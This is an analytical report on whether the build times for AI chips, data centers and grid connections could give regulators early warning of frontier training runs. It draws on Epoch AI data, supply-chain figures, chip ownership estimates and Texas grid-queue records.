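# Lead times for chips and data centers as early warning of large AI training runs

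## Why long build times might warn regulators

Developers make an AI model by running a very large calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. This *training run* usually continues for weeks or months without a break and uses thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips. *Compute* means both the processing capacity of these chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Analysts measure the size of a run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because AI chips come in many kinds, analysts often convert a stock of them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed.

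A large training run can't start until working chips, power and cooling are all in place. A chip factory, or *fab*, makes the chips. A cloud company or an AI developer buys them and needs a data center to house them, with enough electricity and cooling equipment to run them.

Power is the most convenient measure of a site's size. *IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, and *facility power* is what the whole site draws, including cooling. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks data center construction. The largest site in its November list, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, is the one Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by a default factor of 1.2 for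 companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

A data center for large AI training runs cannot be built quickly, and each part of its supply chain has a *lead time*, the time from the decision to obtain something until it is ready for use. While the developer waits, the project leaves observable signs, or *traces*, such as orders, permits, cleared land, and a place in the queue for a grid connection. A regulator who wants to examine a training run before it starts might therefore learn of it from these traces.

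### The argument, premise by premise

The case for this kind of early warning rests on five claims.

1. The largest training runs need very large computing capacity.
2. Such capacity takes a long time to build.
3. Building it leaves traces that outsiders can observe.
4. Governments can recognise those traces for what they are.
5. Governments can then decide and act before the run begins.

All five have to be true of the same run. The need for capacity is clear for the largest runs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 100,000 H100e, and says frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest run two years later would need around 2.5 million H100e. There are also few such projects to watch. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only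 a handful of companies can carry out frontier runs, each does so once or twice a year, and a run takes up much of the company's compute for months.

However, the list doesn't show that a run needing large capacity also needs new capacity. A developer who already owns the chips, or can rent them, has nothing to build, so a regulator may learn nothing about the run even if the claims about construction are true.

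To act in time, a government needs legal grounds to step in before anything has gone wrong. Compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties, can provide them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has become a common threshold for extra scrutiny, and that a threshold can trigger an audit or risk assessment before the run starts.

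### The case for detectability

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders can see large concentrations of AI chips. They point out that chips are physical objects that need racks, cables, cooling and a building, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can easily copy and share. The most advanced chips also come mostly from a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues rate the detectability of compute as high, of skilled people as medium, and of data and algorithms as low.

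By early 2024, Amazon's cloud division had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 2,500 servers draw about 25 MW, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Such a facility can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and its owner must go through a complicated process to get permits and power. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is about forty times the power of that cluster's servers, so the argument from size has become stronger since. Epoch AI finds these sites on satellite images by the rows of giant chillers beside the buildings. Construction also takes a large workforce, with around 3,000 people working on OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, in July 2025.

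Sastry and colleagues concede that some data centers may sit underground or inside other industrial buildings, where satellite images would miss them. Training spread over many smaller sites, if it becomes practical, would make each site less conspicuous. They also note that most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware rather than an AI supercomputer, and that a regulator who has found the right building still does not know which models are inside. Finding out would require the owner to monitor the machines and report on them. This raises privacy problems, and much of the capacity belongs to cloud companies whose customers rent it remotely.

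Later events support the point about users. xAI built its Colossus 1 site in Tennessee to train its own Grok models, but Epoch AI's 2026 data on the largest sites list Anthropic as the user. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene after building had begun, and the 2026 data now list Microsoft as that expansion's owner and user. A regulator can tell from a construction site that a certain amount of AI capacity will probably exist at a certain place around a certain date, but cannot be sure who will train what on it.

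A regulator verifying compliance with a treaty would have a serious problem if it only partly understood a site. Early warning requires less information, since a partly understood site is already a reason to ask the owner about it. But asking takes time, which shortens the warning.

Governments also have to notice the site. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public map covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Epoch adds a planned site only once construction has started, so its map cannot give warning before then. A government can supplement public sources with classified ones, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and in many places it receives the permit application itself.

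Sastry and colleagues write that public information on compute could help forecast which actors will matter and what AI might be capable of in the coming years, though they offer this as an illustration, not a recommendation. Predicting when one training run will happen at one site is harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still listed the time it takes to build an AI data center among the questions that needed answers.

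### How long each step takes

Four months later, in September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. They sorted the estimates by how much a developer invests in compute, because larger investments face obstacles that take longer to overcome.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
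|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade an existing fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho judged each number from a few cases, some of which are better evidence than others. For renting, they looked at what cloud companies offer. Google Cloud takes reservations six hours to three days ahead, and a customer can get hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months, enough for a run of about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For buying, they used the expansion of a Meta supercomputer by 10,000 chips, which took six months, and analysts' reports that H100 orders took tens of weeks to arrive. The figure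 for an ordinary data center is what they consider typical, and they mention xAI's first Colossus site, finished in 122 days, as an astonishing exception.

The range for very large sites is the least reliable. Their text gives one to three years for the building, and their table gives two to three for the building and power plant together. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, one of the cases they based the range on, had an expected lead time of four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. They nonetheless chose a figure near the low end because companies build large campuses in parts and can work on several parts at once. That choice has held up so far, as Epoch projected in its November 2026 ranking that Hyperion will be complete in 2028. They also chose a low figure for power plants, guessing that demand from AI companies would remove some of the obstacles that made large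 American plants take two to six years in the past.

Edelman and Ho estimated that upgrading a fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for ASML's machines to arrive and further time to install and tune them. A new fab in the United States has typically taken two and a half to three years to construct, not including permits. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a similar estimate on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output.

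Regulators could use lead times as early warning, but Edelman and Ho wanted to show that AI companies' compute would grow more slowly, because each tenfold increase adds about a year of waiting. No slowdown is obvious yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The lead times may still be about right if companies have found ways to keep growing despite them, for instance by starting the next site before the last one is finished.

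A bigger difficulty in reusing the table is that sources start counting at different points. Edelman and Ho admit that their definition is vague. For a fab, their count starts when investors can credibly signal that they will pay and ends somewhere between the first chips and full production. Epoch's construction data start later, at visible land clearing, and on that basis GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years until operation. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) starts earlier, at the first planning, and finds ten years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, where the grid is the obstacle. The gap between two years and ten comes partly from differences between places and partly from paperwork done before construction begins.

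### From lead time to usable warning

None of these figures is yet a measure of warning. A lead time starts with a decision, which usually happens in private. What a regulator gets is *notice*: the time from the moment somebody recognises a trace as a sign of large AI capacity until a run can start on that capacity. Then the government has to find out what the company plans, decide what to do about it, and do it. That is its *response time*, and whatever remains is *usable warning*:

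**usable warning = (earliest start of the run − date someone recognises the trace) − response time**

In a hypothetical case, a company decides on 1 January 2027 to build a campus and clears the land on 1 July. On 1 October 2027, a government analyst concludes that the site is for large-scale AI. The first building opens on 1 October 2028 with enough chips for the company's planned training run, and the last opens a year later. The government needs nine months to respond.

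Although the lead time of the whole campus is 33 months, the government gets only 12 months of notice and three months of usable warning. If the analyst is unsure and waits until the chillers arrive on 1 April 2028, notice drops to six months and usable warning to minus three, so the company could start its run three months before the government is ready to act. If the government mistakes the date of the last building for the earliest start, it will believe in October 2027 that it has 15 months of usable warning when it has three.

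Each term in the formula can go wrong separately. A longer lead time gives regulators more warning only if the extra months come after they recognize what is being built, so two more years of confidential negotiation with a utility wouldn't help them. They would gain two years if a conspicuous building sat empty that much longer waiting for power, provided the company had no faster way to get electricity.

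### Parallel steps, early phases and the length of the run

Companies do many of these steps at the same time, so adding up the rows of the table to get a decade of warning would overstate it. If chips take six months, a building 18 and a grid connection 30, a company that orders all three on the same day waits 30 months, not 54, because the slowest step determines the total. Getting the chips or the building sooner would not shorten the wait. A way around the grid connection could shorten it by up to a year, at which point the building would become the slowest step.

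The years it takes to build a fab also mostly don't add to the warning a regulator gets before a particular training run. A developer buys chips from fabs that are already operating, so a new fab delays a run only if existing fabs cannot meet the order. A regulator can learn something from news of a fab about how much compute the world will have several years later, but very little about who will use it.

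Some steps must happen in order, such as finishing the roof before installing racks of chips. In its data on construction speed, Epoch AI assumes that the interior work, racks and network take 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. On that assumption, a government that first notices a site when the roof is finished has about five months' warning, which is less than the response time in the invented case.

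Large campuses also open in stages, and a developer may need only the first. For example, the Abilene site, which Crusoe built and where Oracle owns the chips, has eight buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began at the end of May 2024. The first building was fully running around 26 September 2025, 16 months later, with 127,000 H100e. A second followed in December. Epoch estimates that the last two came into operation around 1 November 2026, 29 months after the start, bringing the total to 1,019,000 H100e and 824 MW of IT power.

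Both dates fit the table of lead times fairly well, though the fit is not fully independent evidence because Abilene was one of the cases behind the table. The first building cost an estimated $3.9 billion and took between one and two years, while the whole campus cost $31.2 billion and took between two and three. Only the first date matters for early warning, because by then the site already had 127,000 H100e, more than the roughly 100,000 on which xAI trained Grok 4. A regulator who planned around the completion of the campus would have been more than a year late. Training may have begun even earlier. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* says that Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025, which allowed the site to begin early training.

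A small site does take longer over the same calculation, and that brings in the last element, the length of the run. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With the round figures that Edelman and Ho use, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for an H100 and 30 percent of that in practice, Abilene's first building would need

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (127,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

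or about five months. If the government's aim is to act before the run begins, these months are no help. If the aim is to act before the finished model exists, they count in full. In the invented case, a run of five months would turn three months of usable warning into eight, and minus three into two.

The extra time is useful only if the government can interrupt a run that is already going, which is more drastic than asking a company to wait. Developers also save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a run stopped after four of its five months leaves a copy that may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but it sees economic reasons against runs longer than about nine months, a limit it expects the trend to reach around 2027. A developer with more chips can also finish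 sooner. All eight buildings at Abilene together would need 19 days for a run the size of Grok 4's.

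## Chip factories and chip orders

A data center like the one at Abilene runs on chips that a handful of companies made months earlier. TSMC makes most of the processors, and three other companies make the memory that sits beside them. TSMC then joins the processors and memory in one package, and server manufacturers build the packages into racks. Most of these companies report to shareholders, and those reports are the main public evidence of how many AI chips exist and how many are coming.

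Outsiders learn of a new chip factory years before it produces chips, but the news is about the world's chip supply, not any particular buyer. An existing factory makes a chip in months. The chip's sale reveals more about a particular buyer, but the chip may already be running by the time outsiders hear of the sale.

### From the fab to the finished server

Bringing a fab to full output is the slowest step. TSMC estimates that it takes three to five years from the start of construction. In the United States, a federal environmental review may come first. These reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, although Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI expected them to be less of an obstacle by 2025. Permits, subsidy applications and TSMC's announced investment plans make a new fab very hard to miss.

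Inside the fab, lithography machines print circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. The wait for ASML's lithography machines was 12 to 18 months in 2025, according to Edelman and Ho, and has probably not become shorter since. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), large customers of the memory maker SK Hynix have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and its ASML machines. ASML's reported orders can therefore point to extra chip production about two years ahead. But phone and memory chips need the same machines, so a rise in orders is only weak evidence about AI.

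A new production line also produces many faulty chips at first. The share that works is the *yield*, and outsiders mostly have to guess it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts typical yields for advanced processors at 50 to 85 percent, with larger chips failing more often. Yield can rise without any visible construction. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips needed a new packaging process, which had low yields until a change to one of the printing masks fixed the problem in late 2024.

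The processor then needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. *Advanced packaging* puts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nearly all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. Packaging can't start until the memory arrives, so late memory deliveries hold up processors that have already been made.

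Epoch AI estimates that about ten weeks pass between finishing a wafer and selling the chip. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, who assemble the racks and send them to the final owner.

| Step | Time | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Build a fab | 2–3 years | permits, subsidies, TSMC's investment plans |
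| Bring it to full output | 1–2 years | TSMC's revenue |
| Get lithography machines | 12–18 months (2025 figure) | ASML's reported orders |
| Start up a new packaging line | 12–18 months | investment plans, deals with suppliers |
| Supply memory for a chip | 8–16 weeks before the sale | memory contracts, memory makers' revenue |
| Package and test a chip | 6–10 weeks | analysts' estimates of packaging capacity |
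| Assemble, deliver and install servers | weeks to months | Nvidia's sales, cloud companies' filings |

The figure for a new packaging line is the least certain in the table. It comes from the website Live in the Future, which describes it as the time needed under ideal conditions.

How long a buyer waits depends mostly on the queue. With memory and packaging sold out in 2026, a buyer who has reserved nothing may well wait longer than the half year Edelman and Ho estimated, while one with a standing order may not wait at all. A regulator can't tell from outside which kind of buyer a company is.

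### Which step limits output

To find the bottleneck, Epoch AI compares the world's output of each component with how much of it the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) use. They used 98 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the four companies' share fell to around 85 percent.

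The four designers' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) use rose from about two thirds in 2024 to nearly all of it in the second half of 2025, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three suppliers were effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027.

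Memory therefore looks like the tightest step now, but the other steps have little spare capacity. TSMC's chief executive told shareholders in June 2026 that packaging was "extremely tight and sold out through 2026," according to INDmoney's *TSMC's Monopoly Isn't Chips; It's the Glue Holding AI Together*. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described shortages of advanced wafers, packaging, production equipment and the boards that chips sit on. If memory makers caught up with demand now, output would probably rise somewhat before one of these other shortages limited it.

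Wafers used to be easy for AI chip designers to get. In 2025 AI chips took about a tenth of the most advanced wafers, and a designer who wanted more could outbid a phone maker. That is changing as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60 percent of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027, according to the news site The Decoder.

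Chip factories could still shift some wafers from phones to AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers now going to smartphones would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. Epoch counts each TPU v7 as 2.3 H100e, so the TPUs would add about 3.5 million H100e. This shift would need extra memory and packaging but no new fab, so a government that watched only for fab construction would miss it.

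### Orders and filings as traces

Analysts can estimate chip output fairly directly from some company reports. TSMC publishes its revenue every month and the share from each manufacturing process every quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, its 3-nanometer wafers brought in $8.01 billion. Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer and gets about 400,000 wafers, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of 385,000. Epoch's quarterly estimates for 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's.

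That is good agreement, but it covers wafers of every kind. In 2025 Apple probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. TSMC's revenue tracks AI more closely now that AI uses more than half of these wafers, but the monthly figure still includes everything TSMC sells.

Epoch estimates the size of the world market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) starting from what suppliers have told investors, such as SK Hynix's statement that HBM made up about 40 percent of its revenue from working memory in late 2024. It then divides a supplier's HBM sales by that supplier's estimated market share. Epoch trusts the annual totals, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, more than its figures for any single quarter.

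Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers extend further into the future. In October 2025 it had committed $50.3 billion to manufacturing, supply and capacity. Nvidia attributed this to "long lead and cycle times" in its quarterly filing, quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. Its supply commitments reached $279 billion by August 2026 and $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Including commitments to customers, the total is $540 billion, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

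If the categories match, Nvidia's supply commitments grew almost eightfold in about a year. Chip output won't grow eightfold as a result. The August total consisted mainly of long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026), a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap. Memory prices have been rising, so part of the increase reflects higher prices. Nvidia may also be reserving supply for more years ahead than before.

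The deals behind the total are more informative about timing. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar agreements with six suppliers of packaging, testing and other components, with the extra supply due from 2027 through 2028. Nvidia announced some of its commitments itself. One press release, which appears in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, names the packaging company Amkor and the server manufacturer Foxconn. A government can learn from these deals, one to two years ahead, that Nvidia expects to sell many more chips, but the deals don't show who will buy them.

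Commitments don't always lead to chips in use. When the United States began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase obligations it could no longer use. Epoch AI estimates that 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s went unsold.

Buyers' filings come closer to identifying a particular project. Large cloud companies publish their total capital spending, but not how much of it goes to AI chips. They also report leases they have signed that have not yet begun. The credit rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of these leases at the largest cloud companies in early 2026. The buildings are often still under construction or being fitted out, so the leases can give a year or more of notice. But the total alone doesn't show which buildings the leases cover or what the tenants will do in them.

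Chip counts are easier to estimate for smaller companies that do little except rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest of them, reported that it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, including the rest of the server and network. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip ownership combines the power figures with the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling to estimate that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e in operation. At typical rental prices these chips would have earned around $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

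CoreWeave also told investors early in 2026 that it expected to have about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would double its capacity. This forecast gave advance notice of the expansion but didn't show which customer would use the chips.

Press reports of single orders are harder to use. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene, but Epoch AI points out that the servers and networking for that many chips should cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may also cover a later expansion or equipment other than computers. An estimate of the site's size based on the dollar figure would therefore be twice as large as one based on the chip count. Customers can also cancel or postpone orders, as some did with Nvidia's first Blackwell racks because of overheating.

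### A ceiling on new compute

A government can estimate how much new compute the world could produce in a year because every high-end chip passes through one of a few factories. Packaging capacity is a good basis for this estimate, since analysts publish estimates of TSMC's capacity and few other companies can package these chips at scale.

The calculation needs the amount of compute that comes out of one packaging wafer. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were in operation, on the assumption that chips start work one quarter after their sale. The difference of 4 million H100e is therefore roughly what companies sold in the last quarter of 2025. When TSMC packaged those chips, about eight weeks before their sale, its capacity was around 60,000 wafers a month, or 180,000 a quarter. The four large designers used about 85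 percent of it:

4,000,000 H100e ÷ (180,000 × 0.85 wafers) ≈ 26 H100e per wafer

Epoch's sources put TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. If AI chips took all of it for a year, the result at 100,000 wafers would be

100,000 × 12 × 26 ≈ 31 million H100e a year.

INDmoney gives a higher target of 125,000 to 130,000 wafers, and at 130,000 the same calculation gives about 41 million H100e. Both estimates are well above the 20 million H100e that companies had sold in total up to 2025. The range also fits the sales trend. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would rise from 4 million H100e a quarter in late 2025 to 10 million a quarter by late 2026, or 40 million a year.

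Real output would fall below this figure because memory is scarcer than packaging, customers outside the big four take some of the capacity, and some finished chips sit in warehouses. The more serious error is that the figure understates computing power, because newer chips do more calculation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined compute of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter. Larger chips also take up more of a packaging wafer, which offsets part of the gain. A cautious government might still raise the figure by half, to a ceiling of 47 to 61 million H100e.

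The estimate also leaves out growth in TSMC's capacity after 2026 and packaging by other companies. Intel has a competing process but, according to Live in the Future, has never shipped it in the volumes Google or Amazon would need. Chinese companies also make their own AI chips. Such a ceiling stays valid for about a year, roughly the time it takes to bring a new packaging line into use.

The ceiling helps a government mainly by ruling out some scenarios. For example, it can reject a forecast of 200 million new H100e in 2027 because the factories to make them don't exist. The ceiling also limits how many very large training runs could take place at once. If recent growth continues, the largest run in 2027 would need around 2.5 million H100e, so 31 million would be enough for about twelve runs of that size.

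Because the ceiling leaves room for twelve, it can't give warning of any one of them. A single company could assemble 2.5 million H100e out of a year's production without changing the world total. Most of the chips will also be used for something other than training frontier models. Cloud companies rent them to thousands of customers, and Meta and Google use them to choose advertisements and posts. Production figures don't show where the chips go or how they are used.

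### Tracing chips to their owners

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these numbers chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100e. Adding Epoch's estimates for xAI (550,000) and CoreWeave (852,000, including chips not yet installed) brings the total to 15.7 million. The number of physical chips is smaller, since a new chip counts as two or more H100s.

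Epoch AI estimated who bought the chips rather than tracking them. For the large cloud companies, it divided up Nvidia's total sales using analysts' estimates, capital spending and Nvidia's own remarks about its customers. Nvidia said, for example, that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter to January 2026. For xAI, Epoch based its estimate on the capacity of two known sites. The estimate that Microsoft bought about 21 percent of Nvidia's output is useful for comparing companies, but not for locating a data center.

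The newest sales figures are similar. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center sales, according to secwatch.observer. But sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, and the public knows least about these buyers. If their purchases keep growing faster than those of the largest cloud companies, the share of chips with a known owner could fall.

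The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the ownership data explains that Epoch assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the data, although they are among the most likely to carry out a frontier training run. Epoch began to fill this gap in September 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Epoch's earlier guess was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025.

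From customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A government can use this estimate to judge how much of the world's compute its own laws could reach, but customs records don't show where chips go once they enter a country. Epoch's map of individual sites covers less than half of the world total, so outsiders can identify the probable owner of far more compute than they can locate.

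Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten still think governments could track every new AI chip from the fab onward, because so few companies make them.

### From sale to use

Chips go into use some time after they are sold. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, and the servers still have to reach a data center and start operating. Epoch's estimate of 16 million working H100e includes a one-quarter lag to represent this delay, which accounts for the whole gap of 4 million between chips sold and chips in use.

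Most of the evidence that chips enter service about a quarter after they are sold comes from CoreWeave. Nvidia first earned significant revenue from Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave offered them to customers in February 2025. The next version went on sale in the second quarter of 2025 and was running at CoreWeave in July. CoreWeave's presentations from early 2025 show about three months between buying chips and earning money from them.

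Epoch AI assumes the lag then shrank to about five weeks by the end of 2025. Chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, so leaving them idle is expensive, and CoreWeave had good reason to time its purchases to the opening of its buildings. Its management also said it had installed over 50,000 chips within weeks of getting access to a data center. CoreWeave is just one experienced company, and others may be slower. If a building is late, a company can also be left with chips it can't plug in.

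Chip sales give early warning only if the lag between a chip's sale and its first use is longer than the time it takes for the sale to become public. Nvidia published its results for the quarter ending 25 October 2026 on 17 November. With a lag of 13 weeks, a chip sold on the last day of that quarter would go into use around 24 January 2027, giving the public nearly ten weeks of notice. A chip sold on the first day, 27 July, would have gone into use three weeks before the results came out.

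With a five-week reporting lag, notice for the last chip falls to 12 days, and the first chip would already have been running for eleven weeks when Nvidia reported the sale. Governments that want to know sooner would have to get delivery dates directly from Nvidia or its customers, or watch the buildings where the chips are going.

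## Grid connections and power equipment

Developers usually ask for electricity well before their chips arrive, so a request for a grid connection can be one of the earliest traces of a data center. The clearest figures come from Texas, where the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was tracking about 474 gigawatts (GW), or 474,000 MW, of requests from large electricity users in June 2026 (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). Around 90 percent of that was for data centers, which is enough power for more than 300 campuses the size of New Carlisle.

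Nobody expects all the projects requesting grid connections in Texas to be built. To use these requests as a warning, a government has to work out which ones are real, who is behind them and what the electricity is for. Public records contain almost none of this information.

### From request to live connection

A large electricity user in the United States starts by telling the local utility, or the owner of the nearest transmission lines, how many megawatts it wants, where, and by when. In Texas this used to cost almost nothing. Matthew Boms, who heads a Texas energy business group, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that companies only had to fill out an information form to get in line.

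The utility then asks for money and evidence. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that the utility AEP Texas wants applicants to pay a study fee, fund construction up front, disclose any overlapping requests, and show that they control the site and can pay.

Next, engineers simulate whether the new load would overload lines and transformers, and how the site would behave after a fault. The fault simulation requires a *dynamic model*, a software description of how the site's equipment reacts when the voltage suddenly drops. Engineers study faults because a data center that switches itself off during a disturbance can make it worse. ERCOT reported in June 2026 that four groups of large loads could together drop more than 3.2 GW in this way.

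If the applicant accepts the results, it signs an agreement with the utility that settles who pays for new lines and substations and how much financial security the applicant must post. The utility builds its part, and the applicant builds the equipment on its own side. Finally, the site needs permission to draw power. In Texas, ERCOT must approve a separate request before a new large load can energize, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*.

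Texas used to study large loads one at a time, but it now studies those of 75 MW or more together, in what ERCOT calls Batch Zero. To take part, developers needed a qualifying technical study and a dynamic model by 10 July 2026, and security of $50,000 per megawatt. Projects whose earlier studies were far enough along count as "base load" and effectively keep the capacity those studies gave them (ERCOT, 2026). The others will get an allocation of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032.

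A developer who missed the July deadline has to wait about a year for the next batch before any study begins. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that applications for that batch are due in summer 2027 and the transmission plan for Batch Zero in fall 2027.

### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Once the agreement is signed, the schedule often depends on equipment deliveries. A large campus needs transformers to lower the transmission line's voltage to a level it can use, and switchgear (breakers and switches) to cut off faulty circuits. The International Energy Agency reported in early 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for large transformers and two to three years for cables, almost twice as long as in 2021. Gas turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the largest ones,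 said in late 2025 that its orders and reservations stretched into 2029.

Those waits give a regulator less than four years of warning because, as with chips, a company can order transformers before it has chosen a site and later move them to whichever project is ready first. A manufacturer's order book shows that demand is rising, but usually not where the equipment will go. A turbine order may also come from an ordinary power company with no data center in mind.

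Equipment orders are more useful for checking a project that the government already knows about, because a developer who has paid for transformers is much more likely to build than one who has only filled out a form. ERCOT asks a sample of Batch Zero developers for documents that support their sworn statements. Vegas's examples include purchase orders for long-lead equipment, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the site.

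### Two queues and what outsiders can see

Grid operators also keep an *interconnection queue* for power plants, which is easy to confuse with the queue for large users. In Texas the two are almost the same size. At the end of June 2026, the power plant queue held 1,949 requests totaling about 463 GW, mostly for solar farms and batteries, compared with the 474 GW requested by large users.

ERCOT publishes a monthly report on the power plant queue that lists individual projects, with their location, fuel and expected date, but it publishes only totals for large users. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unsigned website that turns ERCOT's slides into a dataset, describes aggregate slide decks as the only public record. The two totals published in June, 438 GW and 474 GW, show that requests rose by 36 GW, allowing for differences in reporting dates, but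 not whether the increase came from one large campus or many small ones.

The power plant queue can still provide indirect evidence of planned data centers. Gas-fired capacity in the queue grew from 60.7 GW at the end of February, according to ERCOT (2026), to 77.6 GW at the end of June. Demand from data centers probably explains part of that growth, so a large gas plant proposed next to an empty field is worth investigating.

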